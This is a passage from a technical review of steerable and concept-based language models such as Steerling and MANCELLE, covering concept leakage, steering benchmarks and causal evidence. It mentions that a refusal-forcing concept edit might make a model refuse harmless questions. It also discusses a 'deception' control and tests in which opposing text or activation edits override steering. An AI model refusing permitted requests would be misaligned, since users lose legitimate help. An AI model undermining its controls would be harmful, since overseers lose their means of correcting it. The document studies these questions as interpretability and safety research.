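The concept module makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling, because the concept library stays the same size while the transformer grows. In left-to-right models, the fitted curves imply that ten times as much compute reduces the prediction loss by about 13% without the module and 15% with it. For diffusion models, the figures are 11% and 15%. The curves are steeper with the module because it takes up most of the parameters in the smallest models, which puts them at a disadvantage that shrinks as the transformer grows, so the steeper curves don't mean that concept models will eventually overtake the others.

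Madsen and colleagues conclude that the cost is a small, fixed offset that doesn't grow with scale. That is a fair reading of the small models, and the fit that allows for the curve flattening out predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, against an actual 2.72. The matched comparisons stop well short of Steerling's training budget, though. At full size, the only comparison is with models from other developers:

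| Model | Base model, average of 7 tests (%) | Instruction-tuned, average of 6 tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling's base model scores about 11% below the average of its peers, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. After instruction tuning, the gap is about 26%. It is impossible to say how much of either gap comes from the concept module, because the models also differ in data, compute and architecture, and developers reported most of the scores for their own models. LLaDA, the other diffusion model, is well ahead of Steerling on both averages. None of the peers is close to the best models of 2026, so these results don't show whether a frontier model could include such a module without performing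 worse.

### Leakage, and what the remainder lets through

A concept's score may contain more information than its name suggests, a problem called *concept leakage*. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that encoded the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", which helped it predict "male". It could do this, for instance, by giving young people a score of 0.9 if they wear the team's shirt and 0.8 otherwise. A person would read both scores as "young", but the next part of the model can use the difference in its prediction.

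Leakage makes edits less reliable. Correctly setting the score for "young" to 1 also erases the information about the team, so the prediction may get worse, as *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. The problem is hard to notice because a leaky model can be accurate about both the concepts and the answer. Shuffling the concepts can reveal leakage, since a model that relies on their meanings should then do no better than chance, which is 10% on an image test with ten classes. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used tests of this kind and found strong leakage in an existing design that reads class information from continuous concept scores.

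Steerling's scores are continuous too. Madsen and colleagues point out that leakage wouldn't invalidate their calculation of an edit's effect. If the score for "sports" also encodes gender, each logit still changes exactly as predicted, but an engineer who turns "sports" down also changes how the model writes about gender, which the concept's name doesn't indicate. They rely on the labels to prevent this. During mid-training, they gradually stop substituting labels for predicted scores, because the model has no labels when it is in use.

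Adding unnamed concepts may help reduce leakage. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) discusses a proposal by Sawada and Nakamura, who argued that leakage occurs because the list of concepts is too small to hold all the information the model needs. Unnamed concepts can hold the remaining information. But *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such extra channels as a possible source of leakage, since they may carry information about the named concepts as well as the task. Adding them may therefore make the names more accurate but make suppression of a named concept less complete.

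Steerling has two such channels, the unnamed concepts and the remainder. In the two-number example above, the named concept contributed only 0.2 of the token's logit of 1. Setting that concept's score to zero would leave the logit at 0.8, all from the remainder, which points partly in the same direction as the concept's embedding. An engineer who looked only at the score would wrongly think the concept had been removed.

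Guide Labs calls the remainder a "small correction term" in its software documentation, but the model's accuracy seems to depend on it. When Madsen and colleagues removed it from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, concept contribution rose to 100% by definition, but accuracy on HellaSwag levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. HellaSwag tests choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, and guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. They kept the remainder and, in mid-training, added a penalty on its covariance with the named concepts. This should reduce duplication between the two, but only linear duplication.

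To find out how much of a concept remains after a score edit, one could train a probe to detect it in û + ε, the part of the activation that the edit doesn't change. Ismail and colleagues ran a similar test on their earlier models and found that probes detected concepts better from the concept representations than from the residual ones, an advantage that held as the models grew. But a developer who wants to suppress a concept needs to know how well the probes on the residual representations do compared with guessing.

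## Training the model to respond to edits

Madsen and colleagues found that a late checkpoint from Steerling's pretraining did not steer reliably, and for some concepts the concept module did not respond at all, even though most structure measures looked good. The module's share of each logit had risen from 62% to 85% during pretraining, and the embeddings still matched their names fairly well.

### Steering the pretrained model

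The evaluation covered 72 randomly chosen concepts. The model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, either unsteered or steered by one of two methods: putting the concept's name and description at the start of the prompt, or injecting the concept's embedding at several layers. A separate language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, rated each continuation on two scales from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for quality, meaning fluency and coherence. A quality rating of 1 means the text is understandable but has problems such as awkward phrasing or mild repetition.

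| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

The harmonic mean for steering is 2/(1/1.072 + 1/0.972) = 2/(0.933 + 1.029) ≈ 1.02, which is close to the ordinary average because the two ratings are similar. The harmonic mean penalises a method that does well on only one rating. Unsteered text, for example, has an ordinary average of 0.57 but a harmonic mean of 0.065.

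Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but prompting had the better combined score because its text was much better. Compared with unsteered text, steering reduced quality only from 1.108 to 0.972. Prompted text was much better than both, perhaps because a description gives the model a definite subject to write about.

These harmonic means combine averages over all the continuations, which can overstate a method's performance. If one continuation scores 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and another scores 0 and 2, both averages are 1 and so is their harmonic mean, although neither continuation is useful. Calculating the harmonic mean for each continuation before averaging gave 0.843 for steering. Madsen and colleagues don't give this figure for prompting.

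Steerling's protocol follows AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes the AxBench score as a harmonic mean, calculated for each response, that includes a third rating for relevance to the instruction. Steerling's quality rating partly covers relevance, because the judge also considers whether the continuation follows from the prompt.

### Concepts that never activated

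For roughly a third of the concepts, the concept module's score stayed near zero throughout generation, however strongly the researchers injected the embedding. These were less frequent concepts.

The injection may have changed the text even when the concept's score is near zero. The remainder makes up any difference between the concept sums and the activation, so an embedding added at an earlier layer can reach the output even if the module assigns that concept no score. Madsen and colleagues don't report text ratings for the unresponsive concepts separately, but an engineer who checked the module's scores during steering would have wrongly thought nothing had been injected.

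They attribute both the poor text and the unresponsive concepts to pretraining, which never included injected concepts, so the edit failed their validity condition.

This can't be the whole explanation, because no concept was injected during training, yet about two-thirds of them responded to injection. Rarity probably matters too. The network that scores concepts is trained on few examples of a rare concept, and the concept loss favours a score near zero on all other examples. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) suggests another possibility. It studied 24 families of concepts in ordinary language models and found that steering had no effect where a concept was present but not along a direction aligned with the output. The same may be true of some concepts in Steerling's middle layers.

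### Why the structure measures missed the problem

A concept can look well organised and still fail to respond to edits. Suppose each activation has two numbers, the module scores a tenancy concept by the second, and the concept's embedding is (1, 0). Text about tenancy has the activation (3, 3) and other text has (0, 0), so the score is always right. The embedding also promotes the right words, such as "lease". But injecting the embedding changes only the first number, so the score stays the same at any injection strength.

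Neither the concept loss nor the match between embeddings and names tests whether the module detects an embedding when someone adds it, so both could look excellent even if it doesn't. Pretraining doesn't ensure detection either, since the concept loss trains the scoring network while token prediction trains the embeddings. Concept contribution and the independence loss also don't test for it, because the researchers calculate them on unedited runs.

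When Guide Labs released Steerling in February 2026, it reported that the model detected known concepts well (an AUC of 96.2%). It also reported that over 84% of the contribution to each token came from the concept module, and argued that editing concepts would therefore change what the model does. The argument is reasonable for edits to the concept scores themselves, as long as the remainder stays fixed. It doesn't apply to injection at earlier layers, where a third of the tested concepts failed to activate despite a similar contribution from the concept module.

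Structure scores can therefore be high even when control is poor. They may still help to find faults, since an embedding that promotes the wrong words is unlikely to steer well.

### Two losses and four short phases

To teach Steerling to respond to edits, Madsen and colleagues simulated steering during mid-training. They first needed more precise labels than Atlas's, which apply to whole passages. A passage about tenancy contains many tokens unrelated to tenancy, so they made a dataset of about 400 million tokens, each with its own concept labels. During a steering phase, they injected a concept's embedding only at blanks whose missing token was labelled with that concept.

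Two new losses applied at those positions. The *respond loss* is

L<sub>respond</sub> = −ln k<sub>c</sub>

where k<sub>c</sub> is the concept's score. A score of 0.02 gives a loss of 3.9, and a score of 0.9 gives 0.1, so the loss pushes hardest on concepts that fail to activate.

A high score doesn't guarantee the right words, because the remainder can shrink by as much as the concept's contribution grows. The embedding might also promote filler words. The *express loss* therefore acts on the output:

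L<sub>express</sub> = −ln P(T<sub>c</sub>)

Here P(T<sub>c</sub>) is the total probability that the model gives to a set of words typical of the concept. The researchers chose each set by *lift*, a word's frequency in passages with the concept divided by its frequency in the whole corpus. If "lease" makes up 0.2% of tokens in tenancy passages and 0.01% overall, its lift is 20. A word like "the", which is about equally common everywhere, has a lift near 1. Raising P(T<sub>c</sub>) from 5% to 50% reduces the loss from 3.0 to 0.7.

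Work on other models also supports treating the two goals separately. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered reasoning models with vectors for 53 mathematical concepts, then ran each model's steered output back through it without steering and measured the activation along each vector. In the larger model, the activation moved in the intended direction for 48 of the 53 concepts, but the text changed much less than the activation did.

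The researchers kept Steerling's ordinary token-prediction loss on during the steering phases to keep the text coherent. Without it, the model could satisfy the express loss by writing "lease" in every blank. They switched off the losses that normally shape the concept module.

The training had four 90-step phases, each a single pass through the dataset, and both new losses had levelled off by the fourth. Together the phases took up about 1% of mid-training's 150 billion tokens. The researchers put them near the start so that they wouldn't interfere with the capabilities built afterwards. The drawback is that nothing in the rest of mid-training directly rewarded the model for continuing to respond to edits.

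### What the steering phases changed

In a controlled comparison, Madsen and colleagues trained the pretrained checkpoint on 10 billion more tokens, with a high proportion of mathematics, once with steering phases and once without. The table gives the ratings of steered text.

| Model | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained checkpoint | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Further training, no steering phases | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
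| Further training with steering phases | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |

The steering phases raised the harmonic mean by 0.101, mostly by improving quality. They added only 0.036 to the concept rating, whereas further training without injections had already added 0.136. These results fit the idea that a model needs practice to write coherently around an injected concept. They are much weaker evidence that lack of practice had kept concepts out of the text, since the concept rating had already risen without practice. Each row comes from a single training run, so a difference as small as 0.036 may be noise.

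The phases had little effect on the model's capabilities. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 37.0% to 38.4%, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 43.1% to 41.5%. Scores on three other benchmarks changed by less than one percentage point.

### The final model

The fully mid-trained Steerling scored 1.247 for concept and 1.064 for quality, with a harmonic mean of 1.148. The average of the harmonic means for individual continuations was 0.963. Both results improve on the pretrained checkpoint, but the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the steering phases, because mid-training also changed the data and the masking schedule, limited how many concepts could be active, removed more of the remainder during training, and stopped substituting labels for predicted scores.

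The final model's harmonic mean is also lower than the 1.189 from the short experiment. The concept ratings are almost the same, so the difference is in quality. The response to injection may have faded during the long stretch of ordinary training, or one of the other changes may have affected it.

Madsen and colleagues didn't measure prompting on the final model. The only prompting score, 1.156, comes from the pretrained checkpoint and is slightly higher than the final model's steering score. Mid-training generally improved the model, so it may well have improved prompting too. On this evidence, steering the final model expresses a concept more strongly than prompting the pretrained checkpoint, but has no overall advantage.

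They also don't say how many of the unresponsive concepts stayed unresponsive. They report that, in the short experiment, the model with steering phases activated the target concept after a single injection at γ = 1. This is encouraging, but a better average could come entirely from concepts that already responded.

Guide Labs had published a larger test in February 2026, with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. Steered text scored 0.783 for concept and 1.371 for quality, with a harmonic mean of 0.997. Unsteered text scored 0.015 for concept and 1.633 for quality. Steered text scored much lower on concept and higher on quality than in the later test, which is consistent with gentler steering, although the prompts also differed. This test had no prompting baseline either.

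It is also unclear whether steering still worked after instruction tuning. Madsen and colleagues dropped the respond and express losses at that stage but kept the other concept losses, and they report no steering scores for the resulting model. Concept contribution and the match with names both improved, but those measures had also looked good when a third of the tested concepts were unresponsive.

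*Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) demonstrates a chatbot that runs on the instruction-tuned model. Amplifying "Marine Sea Life" shifts an answer from African animals to fish. Examples like this show that steering can still work, but not how often it fails or how much it harms the text.

### Learning words or learning behaviour

The express loss rewards the model for using words typical of a concept. For a topic such as tenancy law, that is most of what steering needs to achieve, but the loss doesn't distinguish a correct account of a tenant's rights from a wrong one, because both use the same vocabulary.

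Behaviour is harder to control this way, because training on this loss could produce a "deception" control that changes how much the model *writes about* deception but has little effect on whether it deceives anyone. Words with high lift for deception might include "fraud", "lie" and "trick", which a newspaper report on a fraud trial would use often and a fraudulent email would avoid.

The judge in Steerling's evaluation was instructed to rate meaning, whether or not the text used the concept's name, which helps catch text that merely repeats keywords. But nearly all of Steerling's concepts are topics, so a random sample of 72 provides little evidence about behaviour. AxBench has a similar limitation. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that AxBench's concepts come from descriptions of SAE features, not from explicit definitions of behaviour.

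In Plant and Guo's other main example, a chatbot asked to describe a computer scientist wrote about a man. After they suppressed "Person-Role Nouns", the description became gender-neutral, and they concluded that people could use the chatbot to support hiring with more confidence. But they had changed only the wording of a description. The model might still rank a woman's application below an equally good one from a man, and testing this would require giving it applications to rank.

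In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), Guide Labs used concept edits on the base model to reduce the share of harmful prompts that produced harmful answers from 80% to 29%. It suppressed concepts involved in harmful answers, and also copied in the pattern of concept scores from the sentence "I cannot help with that". After this second edit, the model answered a question about making explosives with almost exactly that sentence. The refusal is useful, but copying the scores of a particular sentence comes close to dictating the answer. The same edit might also make the model refuse harmless questions, and Guide Labs gives no results for those.

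An outside test on medical decisions was less favourable. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Steerling could recognise patients who needed urgent help from descriptions of them. In the cases written by a physician, it caught 47 of 132 hazards. The researchers then overwrote the scores of the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. Setting the scores to zero worked best, but it corrected only 17 of the 85 misses and lost 25 of the 47 correct detections. Setting random concepts to zero corrected 26 misses and lost 29 correct detections.

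Basu and colleagues conclude that the edits only perturbed the model in a general way. The totals support this, since the model caught 36% of these hazards before the edits, 30% after the targeted edit and 33% after the random one. Most edits seem to have simply made the model answer afresh. Their explanation, that the concept scores contribute little because 99.92% of them are below 0.01, is less convincing. Steerling has 33,732 named concepts, so the remaining 0.08% is still about 27 concepts, and few passages need more than that.

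The test also provides little evidence about the steering phases, which trained the model to respond to injected embeddings, not overwritten scores. Steerling was also a poor choice for this task. Across all 400 cases, the unedited model raised the alarm for 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases. It could hardly recognise emergencies, so there was little ability for a concept edit to bring out.

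## Training with a separate control input

After pretraining, Steerling's developers trained it in a few short phases to respond to injected concepts. In *conditional pretraining*, developers instead supply a control signal alongside the training text from the start, so the model learns to follow it during most or all of pretraining.

### Labels in front of the text

An ordinary language model learns p(x), the probability of a text x. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model to learn p(x | c) instead, where c is a control code such as "Wikipedia", "Horror" or a web address. They put the code in front of each training text, and a user puts one in front of a prompt. Given the prompt "A knife", the model wrote about a scream and a spider when the code was "Horror", and wrote a product review with a rating of 4.0 when it was "Reviews".

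A single code for a whole document is rather coarse. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used a classifier for toxic language to put a "good" or "bad" mark in front of every sentence. The model still learned from toxic sentences, but came to expect them after the "bad" mark. When started from the "good" mark, its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without marks.

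A model trained with labels can come to depend on them. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) put each web page's domain name in front of its text during training, and the model did worse when the name was missing. Leaving the names out for the last 10% of training fixed this, and the model still responded to them afterwards. It scored 7.3 percentage points higher on common-sense questions when the prompt began with the name of a trivia site than when it began with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also found that training with such labels makes a model easier to steer.

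### Wikipedia or Reddit

These labels share one stream with the text, so later text can work against them. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, use a simple example to explain why they prefer a separate input. Suppose all the training text comes from either Wikipedia or Reddit. An ordinary model has to infer the source f from the text so far, x:

p(next word | x) = Σ<sub>f</sub> p(next word | x, f) · p(f | x)

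Suppose the next word is "lol" with probability 0.01 on Wikipedia and 0.30 on Reddit. If the text so far reads like an encyclopaedia, the model might assign Reddit a probability of 0.1, which gives "lol" a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.039. Adding a few chatty sentences might raise the probability of Reddit to 0.9, which makes "lol" about seven times as likely, at 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.271. If the model had received "Wikipedia" as an input, the probability of "lol" would have been 0.01 both times.

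The chatty sentences can also affect the next word directly, because p(next word | x, f) depends on the text too. That last step ignores this effect. For example, a Wikipedia article that has just quoted a forum thread is more likely to continue with "lol" than one that hasn't. A separate input prevents the text from changing the model's behaviour through the guess about the source, but not from changing it directly.

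### Building 844 controls from another model's features

Castillo and colleagues trained two models, MANCELLE-3B and MANCELLE-400M, with about 3 billion and 400 million parameters. The models' control signals come from a sparse autoencoder for a different model, Google's Gemma 3 4B.

For MANCELLE-3B, the researchers started with the SAE's 65,536 features and kept 16,261, dropping those that were very rare, very common or hard to interpret. A language model judged which features were interpretable, and agreed with the researchers on about 80% of the 150 they checked by hand. They then grouped features with similar descriptions and selected the groups that best covered the training text. The 844 selected groups, called *units*, cover 7,208 features, with a median of five per unit.

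To label the training text, each document is cut into segments of 128 Gemma tokens, and each segment is run through Gemma separately. A unit is active in a segment if any of its features is active on any token. The signal marks between 1 and 48 units as present and up to 48 as absent, and leaves out the rest. For a segment about bread, it might mark "baking" as present and "tax law" as absent. The number of units varies at random so that the model doesn't learn to depend on a particular number.

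### The one-way channel and the loss

MANCELLE has an encoder, which processes the units, and a decoder, which generates the text. Every decoder layer has *cross-attention*, a step that brings in information from the encoder, so the decoder can access the current segment's units at each token. The encoder receives no input from the decoder, so the text cannot change the encoder's results. Steerling, by contrast, computes concept scores from its own activations, which depend on the text.

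The training loss has two parts:

L = L<sub>LM</sub> + 0.1 × L<sub>feat</sub>

L<sub>LM</sub> is the average of −ln p(correct next token), given the earlier text and the units for the current segment. These units describe the segment that the decoder predicts, so by design they provide some information about the correct tokens.

L<sub>feat</sub> trains the decoder to predict which units will be active in the *next* segment. If the decoder assigns probability q to a unit, the loss for that unit is −ln q if it is active and −ln(1 − q) if it isn't. A prediction of 0.8 therefore gives a loss of 0.22 if the unit is active and 1.61 if it isn't. When MANCELLE writes new text, there is no finished segment from which to extract the units, so it predicts them for each new segment and feeds them to its own encoder.

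### Why the decoder comes to depend on the channel

In principle, the decoder could ignore the encoder. Castillo and colleagues prove that this would limit how low its loss can go. Let C be the context, Y the next segment and F the signal. The lowest possible loss for a segment is H(Y | C) without the signal and H(Y | C, F) with it, where H is *entropy*, the average uncertainty that remains. The difference is

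I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

which is the information about the coming text that the signal has and the context lacks.

Suppose the next word is either "simmer" or "deduct" and the signal determines which. If the context makes both equally likely, the average loss is 0.69 without the signal and 0 with it. If the context already makes "simmer" 99% likely, the average loss without the signal is only 0.06, so the decoder can reduce its loss very little by using the signal.

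Most documents stay on one subject, so the second case is common. To create more of the first, Castillo and colleagues *splice* the training documents. They cut the documents at 15% of the boundaries between segments and shuffle what follows, so a stew recipe might continue as a tax guide. At such a join, the signal indicates the new subject while the context still suggests the old one. The signal also marks units as absent if the original continuation would have activated them much more strongly than the new one does.

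In a 400M trial, splicing increased the effect of full-strength steering by about 12% without affecting fluency. The unspliced model could also be steered, so splicing strengthens the model's dependence on the control input but isn't the main source of it.

The proof concerns the average loss, so it establishes little about any single unit. If the decoder ignored a unit that is active in one segment in 10,000, the average loss would barely increase. In Steerling, rare concepts were also the ones that failed to respond.

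### Steering from examples or from a sentence

To steer from examples, a user needs some texts that show the concept and some that don't. Castillo and colleagues used 72 of each. They compute a difference of means over units with known descriptions, rather than over MANCELLE's own activations. They then blend the result with the units the model predicts, using a strength from 0 to 6. At 6, the user's units replace the model's predictions completely.

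A user can also describe a concept in one sentence, such as "financial terms and concepts related to loans and mortgages". A program compares the sentence with the description of every unit, and a small trained network corrects the result. On new concepts, the correction raised the cosine similarity with the example-based vector from 0.03 to 0.41, but the output's concept rating rose only from 1.10 to 1.14 out of 2. Quite different sets of units can apparently lead the model to write about the same subject.

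Sentences work badly for steering *away* from a concept. A sentence describing the concept's absence made the model express it more strongly, presumably because the description still matched the concept's units. Reversing the sign of the original vector worked much better.

### Results without opposing text

Castillo and colleagues tested steering on 100 concepts, with ten unrelated instructions for each. A language model gave every reply three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. With the loans concept at full strength, for instance, MANCELLE-3B explained the price of Kobe beef by comparing it to a high-interest corporate loan.

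MANCELLE had already been trained on this kind of task, because in about 29% of its fine-tuning conversations another model had written the replies around a randomly chosen concept. The researchers therefore also fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an ordinary open model of similar size, on these conversations, with the concept stated in the prompt. This is labelled "trained prompt" in the table. Each row shows results at the strength that gave the highest concept rating.

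| Model | Steering method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B | Units from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| MANCELLE-3B | Units from a sentence | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Difference of means | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Prompt | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Trained prompt | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Prompt | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
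| SmolLM3-3B | Prompt | 1.21 | 1.98 | 1.45 |

Adding a difference of means to Pythia's activations produced words related to the concept, but the text was hardly readable. MANCELLE's lead over prompting on Qwen and SmolLM3 is within the noise. Those two models wrote better text, but they had also trained on more than 20 times as many tokens.

The trained prompt has the highest concept rating. Castillo and colleagues point out that the comparison favours it, because Pythia received the concept in the same form in training and in the test. Still, strong steering doesn't require a separate input, since fine-tuning an ordinary model to follow steering prompts was enough.

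The concept rating also rises unevenly with MANCELLE's strength setting. It was 0.27 without steering, 0.37 at a strength of 3, 1.00 at 5 and 1.31 at 6. Only the highest- and lowest-ranked units reach the encoder, so a weak blend probably changes few of them.

### The matched comparison at 400M

Pythia differs from MANCELLE-3B in its training data and recipe as well as its architecture. For a stricter comparison, Castillo and colleagues trained MANCELLE-400M, which has 412 million parameters, and an ordinary decoder-only model with 399 million, on the same source text with the same recipe. A second control, with 286 million parameters, has the same decoder as MANCELLE-400M but no encoder.

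With units from examples, MANCELLE-400M scored 1.51 for concept and 0.85 for fluency. On the larger control model, prompting scored 0.76 for concept and fine-tuning a few added weights for each concept scored 0.93, both with slightly better fluency than MANCELLE. A difference of means scored 1.43 for concept but only 0.05 for fluency. On the smaller control model, every method scored within 0.08 of these results, so neither the number of parameters nor the shape of the decoder explains MANCELLE's advantage.

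However, the comparison doesn't include a control trained to follow steering prompts. The controls were fine-tuned on the same steered replies, but without the concepts that had shaped them. At the larger size, training Pythia to follow steering prompts raised its concept rating from 0.45 to 1.61. MANCELLE-400M clearly beats ordinary prompting of a matched model, but it might not beat prompting a matched model that has had this training.

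### How much steering survives opposing text

The case for a separate input rests mainly on tests in which the text works against the steering. Castillo and colleagues tested 50 concepts, adding text to each request that was meant to remove the concept from the reply while leaving the reply usable.

| Model and method | Concept before | Concept after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, units from examples | 1.33 | 1.23 | 92% |
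| MANCELLE-3B, units from a sentence | 1.16 | 1.02 | 88% |
| Pythia-2.8B, trained prompt | 1.66 | 1.41 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompt | 1.24 | 0.32 | 26% |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompt | 1.22 | 0.24 | 19% |

The percentages for Qwen and SmolLM3 overstate how well prompting worked. Both models score about 0.3 without steering, so the opposing text removed nearly all of prompting's effect.

The trained prompt did nearly as well as MANCELLE here and kept a higher absolute score, but it did worse in harder tests. In one, the opposing text overrode the steering for 21 of the 47 concepts that the trained prompt had successfully steered, but for only 2 of the 37 steered by MANCELLE with units from examples. In the hardest test, the trained prompt ended at 0.56, while MANCELLE's two methods ended at 1.06 and 0.97. This is good evidence that the separate input adds robustness beyond what fine-tuning on steered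 replies provides.

Part of that robustness follows from the design, because all of these tests used MANCELLE at a strength of 6, where the text has no influence on the units. The tests therefore measure whether the decoder keeps following the units when the text conflicts with them, and it mostly does. At lower strengths, some of the units come from the model's own predictions, which depend on the text. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that someone might be able to manipulate those predictions.

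The advantage disappears when someone can edit the activations. The researchers subtracted each concept's difference-of-means direction from the residual stream and measured how much of the concept they could remove while keeping at least 80% of normal fluency. They removed 39% with units from examples and 23% with units from a sentence, compared with 11% for prompting on Qwen and 16% on SmolLM3. The encoder's signal must enter the decoder's residual stream to have any effect, and an edit there can weaken it like any other activation.

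### What the control input costs

On a combined score for six benchmarks, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, MANCELLE-3B scored 0.317 and the fine-tuned Pythia scored 0.338. Castillo and colleagues attribute MANCELLE-3B's lower score to repetition, since it was trained on the same 54 billion tokens almost ten times.

At 400M, MANCELLE scored 0.154 and the two controls scored 0.221 and 0.213. Repetition can't easily explain this larger gap, because all three models trained for the same number of steps on the same source text. A smaller decoder doesn't explain it either, because the 286M control has the same decoder, and splicing made little difference to benchmark scores.

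An experiment by Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, suggests another explanation. They trained small models on sequences from 32 artificial grammars, with or without labels that identified the grammar, then tested them without labels. Given the first five tokens of a sequence, the model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time, and the one trained with full labels never did. Given 25 tokens, the two models did about equally well. Training with labels had apparently made the model worse at working out the grammar from a little text. MANCELLE may have a similar weakness with short questions, although L<sub>feat</sub> should counteract it.

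Labelling also takes a lot of compute. It took only 5–10% of the compute for MANCELLE-3B because training reused the labelled text so often. Less repetition would require much more labelling. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much compute as pretraining.

### Whose latent structure is it?

MANCELLE's concepts come from Gemma's latent space. The embeddings for its units start as a random projection of the SAE's directions, which roughly preserves the angles between them, although training can change the embeddings. But a user who steers MANCELLE doesn't edit its activations or need to know where it represents loans. The method is better described as a learned input with a vocabulary taken from another model than as control through MANCELLE's own latent structure.

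The SAE may matter only as a source of good labels. Gao and colleagues replaced domain names with meaningless codes and concluded that the main function of the names in pretraining was to group documents by source. Training a second version of MANCELLE on topic labels from an ordinary text classifier could test whether the same is true there. If the second version steered equally well, Gemma's latent structure would have contributed nothing beyond the labels.

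In *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict concepts, which were features from a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2, compress the predictions into one vector and insert that vector among its own activations. Amplifying a feature for website addresses made the model write addresses, as it did in GPT-2, but the evidence for steering consists of examples like this. The model gave almost no weight to 5.8% of the concepts, so supplying a concept doesn't guarantee that a model will use it.

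Concepts inside the model may give better control than a learned input. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models* (2024) compared the two in protein sequence models of the same sizes, trained on the same data, and found about three times better control with a built-in concept layer. This result may not hold for English text, or for an input as elaborate as MANCELLE's.

The distinction matters most when removing a concept. Marking a unit as absent makes MANCELLE less likely to write about the unit's subject, but the decoder may still represent that subject in its activations. To remove it from the activations, an engineer would have to search them for a direction that represents the subject, as in any other trained model.

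## Testing whether the structure caused the change

A user can steer MANCELLE without knowing where it represents a concept, so successful steering is weak evidence about latent structure. Almost any large enough edit to a model's activations changes its output, and an edit can produce the intended change for reasons that have little to do with the concept it is named after.

### What each kind of evidence supports

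*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about a model's internals using Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, with refusal as the example. The lowest rung is *association*, such as a probe predicting from a layer's activations whether a chatbot will refuse a request. The next rung is *intervention*. If replacing the activations changes how often the chatbot refuses, then editing that layer affects refusals on the tested prompts, though other layers may matter just as much and the effect may vanish on new kinds of prompt. The top rung is the *counterfactual*, which concerns a single case, such as which change to the activations would have made the chatbot refuse a particular harmful request that it complied with.

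Evidence from one rung can't establish a claim on the rung above. Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They attributed this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

An engineer can try to reach the top rung with a neural network by rerunning the same prompt with an edit, but the answer depends on what the engineer holds fixed. In Steerling, for example, raising a concept's score changes the output only if the engineer also holds the remainder fixed.

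A vector can be a *handle* for steering a model without being a variable the model computes with. If adding a vector reliably makes a chatbot more polite, the vector is a handle. This doesn't by itself show that the model represents politeness along that vector and uses it to decide how polite to be. The vector may mix several concepts, or many other vectors may work equally well. The edit may also change behaviour through a pathway that the model never uses on its own, as in the small network that Makelov and colleagues built. If the model doesn't compute with that direction, deleting it won't remove the concept.

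| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the concept accurately | The activations contain the information | Whether later layers use it |
| Steering shifts the output | The edit has an effect on the tested prompts | Whether other edits of that size would do the same |
| A stronger push has more effect, and the opposite push reverses it | The effect depends on the direction | Which concept the direction stands for |
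| A calculation made beforehand predicts the effect | The experimenter knows something about how the edit reaches the output | Whether the effect is the wanted one |
| The effect survives new wording, formats and tasks | The direction follows the concept more than the details of one test | Whether the model uses it when nobody edits it |

To test whether a behaviour normally depends on a concept, an experimenter has to remove the concept and see whether the behaviour weakens on ordinary inputs. Even then, self-repair can hide the dependence, because other parts of the model may compensate for the removal.

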